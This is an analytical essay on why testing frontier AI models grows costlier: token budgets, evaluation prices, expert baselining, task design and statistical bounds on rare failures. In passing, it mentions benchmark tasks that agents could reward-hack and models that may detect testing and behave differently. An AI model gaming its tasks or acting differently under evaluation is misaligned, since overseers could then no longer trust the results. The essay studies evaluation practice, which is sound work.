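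Even a perfect estimate for one year wouldn't show how fast the need is growing. In the formula $E = k \times C^{a}$, it would help determine the starting level $k$ but not the exponent $a$.

The most direct way to find out whether testers have enough money and time is to repeat their work with more of both. A second team could take a model that has already passed its release tests and examine it with ten times as much. If the second team reached the same conclusions on several models, the original effort was probably enough. If the second team found dangerous abilities or weak safeguards that the first had missed, the original effort was too small. Comparing models of different capability in this way would also provide evidence about $a$. If the extra effort made little difference for older models but changed the conclusions about newer ones, the effort needed would be rising.

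Faults that appear after testing are another clue to whether there was enough testing, as they are for chips. The UK institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star. That suggests developers' own testing misses too much, but a developer may have known about a gap and failed to fix it, or chosen to release the model anyway. To find out, investigators would need to compare the institute's findings with what the developer knew at the time.

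## Why does running a test cost more as models improve?

The cost of each attempt at a task has risen steeply, though running the model is only one part of an evaluation. New models solve the short tasks, so testers need longer ones, and an agent has to process more text to finish a longer task. Providers charge for that text by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one. People testing a frontier model benefit little from the quickly falling price of any given level of ability, because they have to pay the new model's price.

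### What the money buys

In 2022, testing a language model mostly meant sending it questions and scoring the answers. HELM, a test suite from Stanford, had 42 sets of questions. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running one model through all of them cost between $85 and $10,926 for models that researchers paid to use online. The whole project covered 30 models for roughly $100,000, or about $3,300 each. These are historical prices for models now far out of date.

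The more recent Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, ran 21,730 rollouts for about $40,000. They covered nine models on nine tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Each model cost about $4,400, not much more than HELM's average, for about 2,400 rollouts at an average of $1.84 each.

The same money pays for far fewer attempts at PaperBench, an OpenAI test in which an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, each paper cost about $400 in model use and $66 for another AI model to grade the result. Each attempt also needed up to 12 hours on a graphics processor. The total was about $9,500 for one agent, or $475 per paper.

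Some tests require the agent to train its own models, so part of the cost is for hardware. OpenAI's MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics processor for each of 75 data-science competitions. Running it with an early version of o1 cost about $5,500, of which about $2,700 was for the processors. Cheaper tokens would not reduce the processor cost.

Such tests aren't always the most expensive, because testers can limit how long they run. METR's RE-Bench stops each of its seven research tasks after eight hours, and Hugging Face estimates that the hardware for one pass costs $140 to $840. The limit also prevents METR from learning whether an agent that fails in eight hours would have succeeded in two days.

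### Single long trials

Open-world evaluations, described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), are among the most laborious tests to run. Testers give an agent one long, messy, realistic task and then read the record of what it did. They can step in when something unrelated to the agent's ability blocks it, such as a CAPTCHA. Kapoor and colleagues expect testers to need more of these trials as models saturate simpler tests.

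In one such trial, an Anthropic researcher had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost about $20,000, and the resulting compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In another trial, the software company Cursor had agents build a web browser, which used about 3 billion tokens and cost between $10,000 and $50,000.

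Kapoor and colleagues ran a smaller trial of their own, in which an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with one avoidable human intervention. The trial cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app accounted for only $25. The rest paid for the agent to check, over ten days, whether Apple had finished its review. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Cost can therefore be a poor guide to how hard a task is, and Kapoor and colleagues found no clean relationship between the two across the trials they surveyed.

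| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost | Average cost of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One model on 42 sets of questions | $85–$10,926 | $2–$260 per set |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | One model on nine agent tests | about $4,400 | $1.84 per rollout |
| MLE-Bench, early o1 | One agent in 75 competitions | about $5,500 | $73 per competition |
| PaperBench, o1 | One agent on 20 papers | about $9,500 | $475 per paper |
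| iPhone app | One attempt | about $1,000 | $1,000 |
| C compiler | One attempt | about $20,000 | $20,000 |

The total cost of an evaluation has risen much less than the cost of an attempt, because testers make fewer attempts. But one success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. Estimating its success rate from 100 attempts at the C compiler would cost $2 million.

### Why longer tasks take more tokens

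An agent works in steps, and at each step the model normally reads the record of everything it has done so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, doubling the number of steps from 100 to 200 quadruples the total tokens the model processes, from about 5 million to about 20 million.

Testers can limit this growth by replacing the older part of the record with a summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) did this whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. With regular summaries, the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but a longer task still needs more steps.

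*More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the number of tokens an agent needs to complete a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. AISI measured this on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, using the fewest tokens with which any agent had succeeded at each task. Because AISI counted only these most efficient successes, wasteful agents are unlikely to explain the pattern.

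The method could still bias the slope in either direction. Many agents solve the short tasks, so one of them is likely to succeed with unusually few tokens, while a long task may have only one or two successes to choose from. That makes the slope look too steep. But the data leave out the tasks that no agent solved, and these may need the most tokens, in which case omitting them would make the slope look too shallow.

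Harder tasks also take more tokens in other tests, but the rate of increase varies. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) compares hard and easier tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The shortest successful attempt at a hard task typically took about 24,800 tokens written by the model, twice as many as for an easier task. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which covers 3,840 attempts at mathematical programming problems, token use rose with the time the fastest people had needed, but no single power law fitted the results.

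### What a token budget can hide

Testers usually cap the tokens an agent may use in one attempt, and an agent that reaches this token budget fails the task even if it was close to finishing. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester with a 10-million-token budget would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could complete the test with a larger budget.

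Older models tended to get stuck early, so small token budgets limited them less. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released from November 2025 onward could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of the institute's tasks went unsolved until it raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

The budget also greatly affects estimates of the time horizon. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimate of the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14.

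Progress over time also looks faster with the larger budget. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the horizon triples on the large budget in the time it takes to double on the small one. A tester who never raised the budget would therefore underestimate the newest models by more each year.

So far, the larger budget is affordable. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average, and every run cost less than $60. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell et al.) describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks. Those 535 runs would cost about $5,350 at $10 each. This estimate is rough because the $10 average comes from a different selection of tasks.

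### How fast could the token bill grow?

AISI describes the link between human time and tokens as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If $T$ is the number of tokens a task needs and $h$ is the time it takes a person, the natural reading is

$$T = c \times h^{b}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $b$ is between 0.7 and 1.0. With the time horizon growing tenfold a year, tasks at the edge of a new model's ability would need about 5 times as many tokens each year if $b$ is 0.7, and 10 times as many if it is 1.0.

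AISI's budget experiment gives a higher figure. It took 20 times the token budget to raise the horizon sevenfold, which implies an exponent of

$$\frac{\ln 20}{\ln 7} \approx 1.5$$

At that rate, a tenfold longer horizon would need a budget about 35 times as large.

The lower of the two exponents compares short tasks with long ones, while the higher one describes getting more out of the models that exist today. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains why getting more out of an existing model is harder. Redwood expects a model's horizon to rise roughly in step with spending at first and then level off. Past that point, doubling the horizon might take eight times as much computing, an exponent of 3. A better model can go further before it levels off, so it can do longer tasks without needing such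 steep increases in computing.

The higher exponent also describes the budget cap rather than actual spending. Many agents finish or give up long before they reach it, and McFadyen and colleagues also ended a run when the agent kept submitting the same answer. When agents got no feedback on their answers, 34% of runs on the command-line test TerminalBench used the whole budget, compared with 8% or less on each of four other tests. A budget 20 times as large therefore usually costs less than 20 times as much.

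Growth of 5 to 10 times is the better guide to what a success on the longest tasks will cost with next year's model. The 35-fold figure is more relevant to testers who want to know the most a well-funded attacker could get out of a model.

AISI's figures seem inconsistent, though. AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, but a million is 1,000 times a thousand, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even if "thousands" means almost 10,000 and "billions" means exactly one billion, the exponent between a minute and a 40-hour week is about 1.5.

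One possible explanation is that the exponent applies to tokens instead of time. If human time rises as tokens to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, then tokens rise as human time to the power of 1.0 to 1.4, which is closer to the rounded counts. Token needs would then grow 10- to 27-fold a year. But AISI writes in its main text that the computing an agent needs rises in proportion to human time, which fits applying the exponent to time at least as well. McFadyen and colleagues measure difficulty by how often models solve a task, not by human time, so their technical paper doesn't settle the question. AISI lists the work behind the exponent as forthcoming.

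The table applies each rate to the $5,350 evaluation, assuming that the price per token stays the same and that every task gets longer as the horizon grows.

| Exponent | Growth in tokens per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5× | $27,000 | $134,000 |
| 1.0 | 10× | $54,000 | $535,000 |
| 1.5 | 35× | $187,000 | $6.6 million |

Up to March 2026, the institute tested about 13 models a year. At that rate, if the exponent is 1.0, this one set of hacking tests would cost about $7 million a year by the end of the table, or 8% of the institute's current budget. If the exponent is 1.5, it would cost about $85 million a year, almost the entire budget. The bill is small today, but within two years it would depend heavily on the exponent.

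### Why falling prices don't solve the problem

One objection is that AI gets cheaper quickly. Cottier (2025) said in a May talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The figures come from the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch was unsure that they would last.

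Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave a later, lower estimate in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the cost of running a whole test fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025, while Cottier's figures are for the price of a token. Newer models often write much more before they answer, so a test can cost more to run even when each token is cheaper.

For a tester, a 10-fold fall in price may not cancel out a 10-fold rise in tokens, because much of the fall comes from newer, cheaper models that match the score of an older, expensive one. Someone who only wants the work done can switch to the cheaper model, but a tester can't, because the test is meant to measure one particular model. If a developer releases a new frontier model at $15 per million tokens, the tester has to pay that price even if another model now matches last year's best for $1.

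Some of the savings do reach testers. Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of running any model, and a developer testing its own model pays for the computing instead of the list price. But up to late 2025, these savings didn't stop costs from rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on the tests they studied rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even though the tasks didn't get longer, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. Some of the increase may have been a one-off, since the period includes the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering.

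Falling prices also make expensive tests more urgent. Cottier estimated that thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year, and argued that without it people would be unprepared when those abilities became cheap. If prices fall 10-fold a year, a $20,000 project like the C compiler will cost $2,000 next year and $200 the year after. A government that waited for the $200 test would learn about a dangerous ability only when almost anyone could afford to use it.

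### When spending more doesn't help

Spending more to run a test doesn't always produce a higher score. On a web-browsing test in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. On GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, an agent that cost $2,828 scored 28.5% and one that cost $1,686 scored 57.6%. These agents used different models and different software to manage their tools. Hugging Face cites an experiment in which the choice of set-up changed the cost of identical tasks by a factor of 33. Some high bills are therefore due to a poor set-up, and testers could reduce them without learning less.

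Larger budgets also help much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models with budgets well above the usual ones:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
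| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because their usual budgets were already large. That doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. According to AISI, extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code, and a model answering a medical question has no such check.

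Even within cybersecurity, the value of a larger budget depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on both attack and defence. On the attack tasks, raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased the success rate of DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, from 76% to 86%. When the same model had to investigate past attacks, raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Evaluating defensive skill may therefore need much less computing than evaluating attacking skill.

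Better models can also be cheaper to test on the same tasks. In the attack tests, GPT-5.5 solved 94% of the challenges for $42 in total, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76% for $95. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens on four of six tests, counting only the tasks the models could solve. In the more recent *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with about 11 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3, an open model, scored 0.48 with about 35 million.

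This is good evidence that the cost of an old test can fall as models improve, but weaker evidence about the cost of evaluating frontier models, because testers learn little from a saturated test. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* itself, the GPT models used more tokens on larger circuits. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that newer models differed from older ones mainly in solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. The savings in tokens were smaller and less consistent.

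A low cost can also mean that a test didn't measure what the model can do. Claude Fable 5's run on the attack tasks cost only $1.64 because its safeguards led it to refuse all 117 attempts, so its score of 0% doesn't show how well it can hack.

Testers can save money by raising the budget in stages and stopping when the score stops improving. AISI is trying to find the smallest informative budget for each test, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model could solve, so for now testers need some full-length runs on every new model to find those tasks.

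## Is expert human labour the limit?

Testers with enough money can buy more computing power fairly quickly, but people who can write and judge tests for a frontier model are harder to find. Timing people on long tasks has become so slow and expensive that METR estimates how long people would take on most of its longest tasks. Expert labour therefore limits how precisely testers can compare models with people. It is much less of a limit on finding out what a model can do, because several kinds of test don't require timing anyone.

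### Writing, timing and reviewing

Someone has to choose the work for each task, prepare the files, write instructions a stranger can follow, and usually write a program to grade the result. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein called this the most expensive and difficult part of the process.

Longer tasks are harder to write because they leave more room for unclear instructions and unintended shortcuts. Even METR's existing tasks had many problems, and its January 2026 revision removed 15 of the original 170 and changed another 53, or 40% in total. Thirteen only needed a new time estimate. Most of the others had confusing descriptions, had scoring errors or were easy to reward-hack.

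Next, METR times people attempting the task. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR averages only the successful times, so someone who gives up on a 32-hour task after 20 hours has used 20 hours of expert time without producing a baseline.

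Experts also review what the models did, and a longer run gives them more to read. A record of 130,000 tokens is about 100,000 words, which would take more than six hours to read at 250 words a minute. Software that flags suspicious runs can reduce the reading, but it helps less when the result itself needs expert judgement.

Testers write and time each set of tasks once, but they have to review results every time they test a model. Suppose a set has 50 tasks, each model attempts every task six times, and an expert spends an hour reviewing each result. Reviewing then takes 300 hours per model. At 13 models a year, roughly the UK institute's pace up to March 2026, that comes to 3,900 hours a year.

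### What it costs to time people

Lawrence Chan, who was at METR at the time, worked through an example in April 2026. Suppose METR wrote 50 new tasks of 32 hours each and wanted two human baselines for every task:

$$2 \times 50 \times 32 = 3{,}200 \text{ hours}$$

That is 80 weeks of full-time work. Chan estimated that it would easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting writing the tasks. GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost about $100,000 in total, and Chan recalled that many academics found even that shocking in 2024.

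A million dollars for 3,200 hours is about $310 an hour. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's minimum rate as $50 an hour. At that rate, Chan's 3,200 hours would cost $160,000.

Failed attempts and specialist pay could explain most of the difference. If half the attempts failed, and failures took as long as successes, METR would need 6,400 hours, which would cost $960,000 at $150 an hour. Chan's figure is plausible for difficult specialist tasks but probably too high for ordinary programming.

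Lee calculated that one baseline for a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at the minimum rate. The table extends both estimates to a set of 50 tasks with two baselines each.

| Length of each task | Total hours | Cost at $50 an hour | Cost at $310 an hour | Full-time work for one baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 3,200 | $160,000 | $1.0 million | 4 days |
| 160 hours | 16,000 | $800,000 | $5.0 million | 4 weeks |
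| 320 hours | 32,000 | $1.6 million | $9.9 million | 8 weeks |

If the number of tasks stays the same and their length grows as fast as the time horizon, the hours needed to time people on them rise in proportion to capability, so the scaling exponent for this part of the work is 1. The exponent for cost is probably higher because, as Rein told AXRP, longer tasks need people with more specialised skills, who charge more and fail more often.

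These sums are small for a company that spends a billion dollars on a training run, but large for METR, which said it could use about $5 million for all its work on measuring capabilities in 2026. Its earlier baselines cost much less. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors put the cost of baselining at over $150,000, plus spending on infrastructure and bounties. The team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are expensive to create.

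### How METR extended its tests in 2026

In January, METR went from 14 to 31 tasks that it thought would take people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for five of the 31, down from six of the 14, and used estimates for the other 26. The additional tasks came from HCAST, METR's existing collection of software tasks, and had passed quality checks too late for the 2025 paper.

The extra tasks made the results more precise even though METR hadn't timed people on most of the long ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

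This interval is a little too narrow, because METR's calculation treats the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the confidence intervals widened by 14%. This is small compared with what METR gained from having more long tasks.

ErnestScribbler also found that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time barely changed in any of these calculations. But if METR gives its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks will look shorter than they would be for a typical professional, and the horizon will seem to grow more slowly than it really does. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

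METR reported that models had nearly saturated the larger task set within weeks of its release on 29 January. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and there were so few of them that each one strongly affected the estimates. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

The lengths of the much longer tasks in the November update are also estimates, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment and colleagues describe in an appendix how they estimated difficulty and timed people.

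Estimates save much expert time, but METR still needs some measured times to check them against. Five measured tasks are very few for judging how accurately experts estimate the length of work that takes a day or more. They help even less with work that takes months, where estimates may be wrong in different ways.

### When money isn't enough

Some tasks need knowledge that few people have. On AXRP, Rein gave the example of a task based on MD5, an old method for turning a file into a short code. The agent gets an altered version of MD5 and has to find two inputs that produce the same code. Published attacks on MD5 exist, but a person has to know which ones are relevant and how to adapt them. Rein thought METR had only estimated how long this task takes.

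Whoever writes a task like that must also know the field well enough to tell whether it can be solved. As models overtake ordinary professionals, fewer people can write a task that is solvable but too hard for the models. AI systems can't yet replace these experts, as METR found when it asked models to design evaluations.

Plenty of people have the skills for ordinary programming tasks, but Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, because many would have to quit their jobs. Lee may be too pessimistic, since freelance programmers often take on projects of that length. METR could probably recruit them if it paid the market rate, which is well over $50 an hour.

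Cybersecurity tests can also need scarce materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular hacking test. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million.

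These prices depend on who else wants the flaws, not on how long the task takes, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Canal might also have to keep buying new flaws, because a flaw is much less useful for testing once someone publishes it. One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. That would avoid the cost, but it would mean searching for weaknesses in software that other people rely on.

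### Tests that are out of date before they are finished

Extra staff can't remove all the delay in making a test. A hundred people can attempt a hundred tasks at once, but a 320-hour task still takes each of them eight weeks of full-time work. If the models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 40% in those eight weeks.

Test makers therefore have to aim well beyond what current models can do. Suppose the best model's horizon is $h$ when work on a test begins. The test takes $L$ months to make and should stay useful for another $U$ months. By the end of that time, the horizon will be

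$$h \times 2^{(L+U)/3.6}$$

A starting horizon of 16 hours would grow to 512 hours over six months of making the test and twelve months of using it. The test needs at least some tasks longer than that, or it will saturate too early. One person would need about 13 weeks to finish a 512-hour task, so a single baseline would take up half of the six months for making the test.

If a test only has to last three months, its tasks are much easier to build, because the horizon at the end is about 90 hours, or a little over two weeks of work. But the test makers would then have to produce a new test every three months.

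The problem becomes severe at about 625 hours per task, because a full-time worker needs 3.6 months to finish one task and the horizon doubles in that time. Every measured baseline will then describe a task that was much closer to the limits of AI when the worker started than when they finished. This assumes that the horizon keeps growing at its current rate, which it may not.

Some tests have already become outdated almost this quickly. GPQA was very hard for models in early 2024 and nearly saturated about a year later. Chan warned that a new benchmark might be saturated before it was complete.

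### Which tests need fewer expert hours?

A tester doesn't need a human baseline to see whether an agent has built a working compiler. The baseline shows how the achievement compares with human work, for example whether a skilled person would have needed two weeks or six months. This helps with forecasting and with explaining results to the public, but some decisions can be made without it.

Testers can also compare tasks by difficulty without timing anyone. Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, a method from exam design that infers how hard a question is from who answers it correctly. For AI, the method can rank tasks by difficulty based on which models solve them. It can't convert that ranking into human hours unless people are timed on some of the tasks, and it gives only a minimum difficulty for a task that every model fails.

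Software can grade some tasks in seconds, so they need little expert time once written. One example is the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) used a version with added constraints in its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Results are also easy to compare across models because the score is a measurement, not just a pass or fail.

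METR used the same task on the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded that it was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on work that software can check (METR, 2026). METR based this mainly on the speedrun and on information from Anthropic, which came from a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Relying on the developer saves the tester a lot of work but makes the conclusion less independent.

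Tests like this leave out work that software can't grade. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it scored the work automatically. Naam argues that the need for mechanical grading leads test makers to choose clear-cut tasks over the messier ones found in real work.

Developers can also use automatic grading to train their models, so scores on these tasks may rise faster than ability in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that performance on tasks that are harder to check might not have improved as quickly.

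Testers can adapt work that people have already done instead of inventing tasks. SWE-bench, for instance, takes problems that professionals have already found and fixed in open-source software projects, and grades the agent's solutions with software tests. Rein told AXRP that using existing work also gives testers more confidence that the tasks are realistic, although someone still has to convert it into a form that an agent can attempt.

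The drawback is that testers have less control. If the project is public, the solution may be in the model's training data. The project's records may show that a problem took two weeks to close, but not whether someone spent two hours on it or 60. Solutions from private projects are less likely to be in the training data, but testers then need the owners' permission and may be unable to publish the details.

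The mathematics test FrontierMath has a section of problems that nobody has solved. For these, there is no human solving time to measure, and nobody has to write a reference answer. Solving one is strong evidence of ability, since the model can't have copied the solution.

Failure is much less informative than success, because the problem may be too hard for anyone. Checking a long proof can take experts many hours unless a computer can do it. Each problem also works as a test only until someone publishes a solution, because later models may have seen it in training. Testers can compare several models fairly by giving them each new problem at the same time, but this doesn't show how those models compare with next year's.

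In November, METR piloted another approach, which measures how much faster people work with a newer AI model. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each participant had eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

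Each participant spends eight hours on the task, however capable the model is. But testers need new participants for every model, because someone who has already done the task would be faster the second time. With 20 people per model, comparing two models would take 40 people and 320 hours, as much time as two baselines for the 160-hour task in Lee's example.

The result also covers only one task, and it measures how much a model helps people, not what it can do alone. Even this test could eventually saturate, because once participants can get the program close to its fastest possible speed, a better model has little room to improve the result.

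## Can a fixed number of tests be enough?

A fixed number of tests can be enough if the question stays the same. The error in a random sample depends on the size of the sample, not on the complexity of the system. A poll of 1,000 people has about the same margin of error whether a country has 5 million voters or 200 million. Likewise, 3,000 trials without a failure are equally good evidence about a simple model and a very capable one.

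This is the best argument that evaluation effort needn't grow. Its weakness is that the question testers need to answer rarely stays the same. As people use models more widely and for more serious work, testers have to rule out rarer failures, and most ways of shortening a test don't help with those.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of attempts. The chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, we look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

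$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, because a higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number of trials needed as 2,995 and traces the rule behind this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Mechanical and electrical engineers have long used the same approach, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies it to software that sorts things into two classes.

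If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1 in 630. The tester can still get back to 1 in 1,000, but needs about 4,750 trials with no more than one failure.

The formula doesn't include the model's capability, so the number of trials needed doesn't grow with it (the scaling exponent is 0). The cost is also manageable. At $10 a run, the UK institute's average cost for its hacking tests, 3,000 runs cost $30,000. Many safety tests are smaller than that. Of the eight that Kaur examined, seven had at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but the largest had 2,100, too few to rule out 1 in 1,000.

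### What the trials have to be like

The rule works only if the trials resemble real use, are independent of one another and are graded correctly. More capable models make all three conditions harder to meet.

Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages from real users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Some of this gap is deliberate, because the test prompts imitate attackers and most of the users weren't attacking anything. But a clean result on one kind of prompt doesn't limit how often the model might fail on another kind. A fixed set of prompts also covers less of a model's work as that work becomes more varied. And the tests stop resembling real use if the model can tell it is being tested and acts differently.

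Independence fails when test writers produce many prompts from one template. If prompts come in groups of $m$ and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ prompts are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 prompts are worth about 880, and the upper bound is about 1 in 290 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Long tasks make this problem worse. An agent that takes 100 steps has completed one trial, not 100, because a mistake at step 5 affects everything after it. Kaur likewise counts 100 prompts from an expert human attacker as one trial when each prompt builds on the last. The rule therefore requires 3,000 complete runs no matter how long each one takes, and longer runs cost more.

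Grading errors weaken the bound. If a grader misses half of the failures, a clean result limits only the failures the grader can see, so the upper bound on the true failure rate doubles to $6/n$. Graders are likely to miss more failures as the work gets longer and needs more expertise to judge.

### How use and severity raise the number of trials

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be fine for a model that a few hundred people use to draft emails, but it may not be for one with millions of users. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 Thinking avoided violations 99.9441% of the time on the company's safety tests, which still means more than 500 violations per million queries.

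Suppose people use a model $N$ times a year, each failure does $S$ dollars of harm on average, and society will accept $H$ dollars of expected harm a year. The failure rate then has to be below $H/(NS)$, and the number of clean trials needed to show this is

$$n \approx \frac{3NS}{H}$$

The table uses invented figures and sets $H$ at $1 million a year.

| Uses per year | Harm per failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed | Cost at $10 per trial |
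|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30,000 |
| 10 million | $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 |
| 10 million | $10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3 million |
| 100 million | $100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $300 million |

The number of trials rises in proportion to use and to harm. If each tenfold increase in capability doubled both, the number of trials would quadruple, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 0.6.

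In practice, both probably rise with capability, because more people use a better model and trust it with more important work. But they don't have to, since a developer could offer a very capable model to only a few organisations, or keep it away from bank accounts and power stations. People may also accept more total harm from a technology that does more good, as they do with road traffic. If $H$ rises as fast as $N$, wider use doesn't require more trials. Accepting more total harm is reasonable for faulty code, but not for help with making a biological weapon, where one failure could be too many.

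Severity matters much less if it only changes how confident testers need to be. Kaur calculates how many clean prompts it takes to favour a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, starting from even odds. The answer is 458 if releasing an unsafe model is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and 915 if it is 100 times as bad, so a tenfold increase in harm only doubles the sample. Rarer failures make the sample impractically large. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, the 915 prompts become 92,097.

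Chip engineers face an extreme version of this problem. A processor that takes a billion steps a second and goes wrong on one step in a trillion would fail about every 17 minutes. A random sample of a few thousand steps would almost never reveal the fault.

### Finding rare failures with fewer trials

Estimating a rare failure rate precisely takes more trials than putting an upper bound on it. The rule of three requires 300,000 trials without a failure to bound a rate at 1 in 100,000, but Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes 10 million trials.

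Testers can reduce these numbers by looking where failures are most likely. Kim and colleagues gave three small models school maths problems whose names and numbers could be changed, and found that failures clustered around certain values. In one problem, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method learns which values cause failures, tests those values more often, and then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. For one model on one problem, it needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling. For every other combination of model and problem, the reduction was about 17-fold or less, and sometimes there was none.

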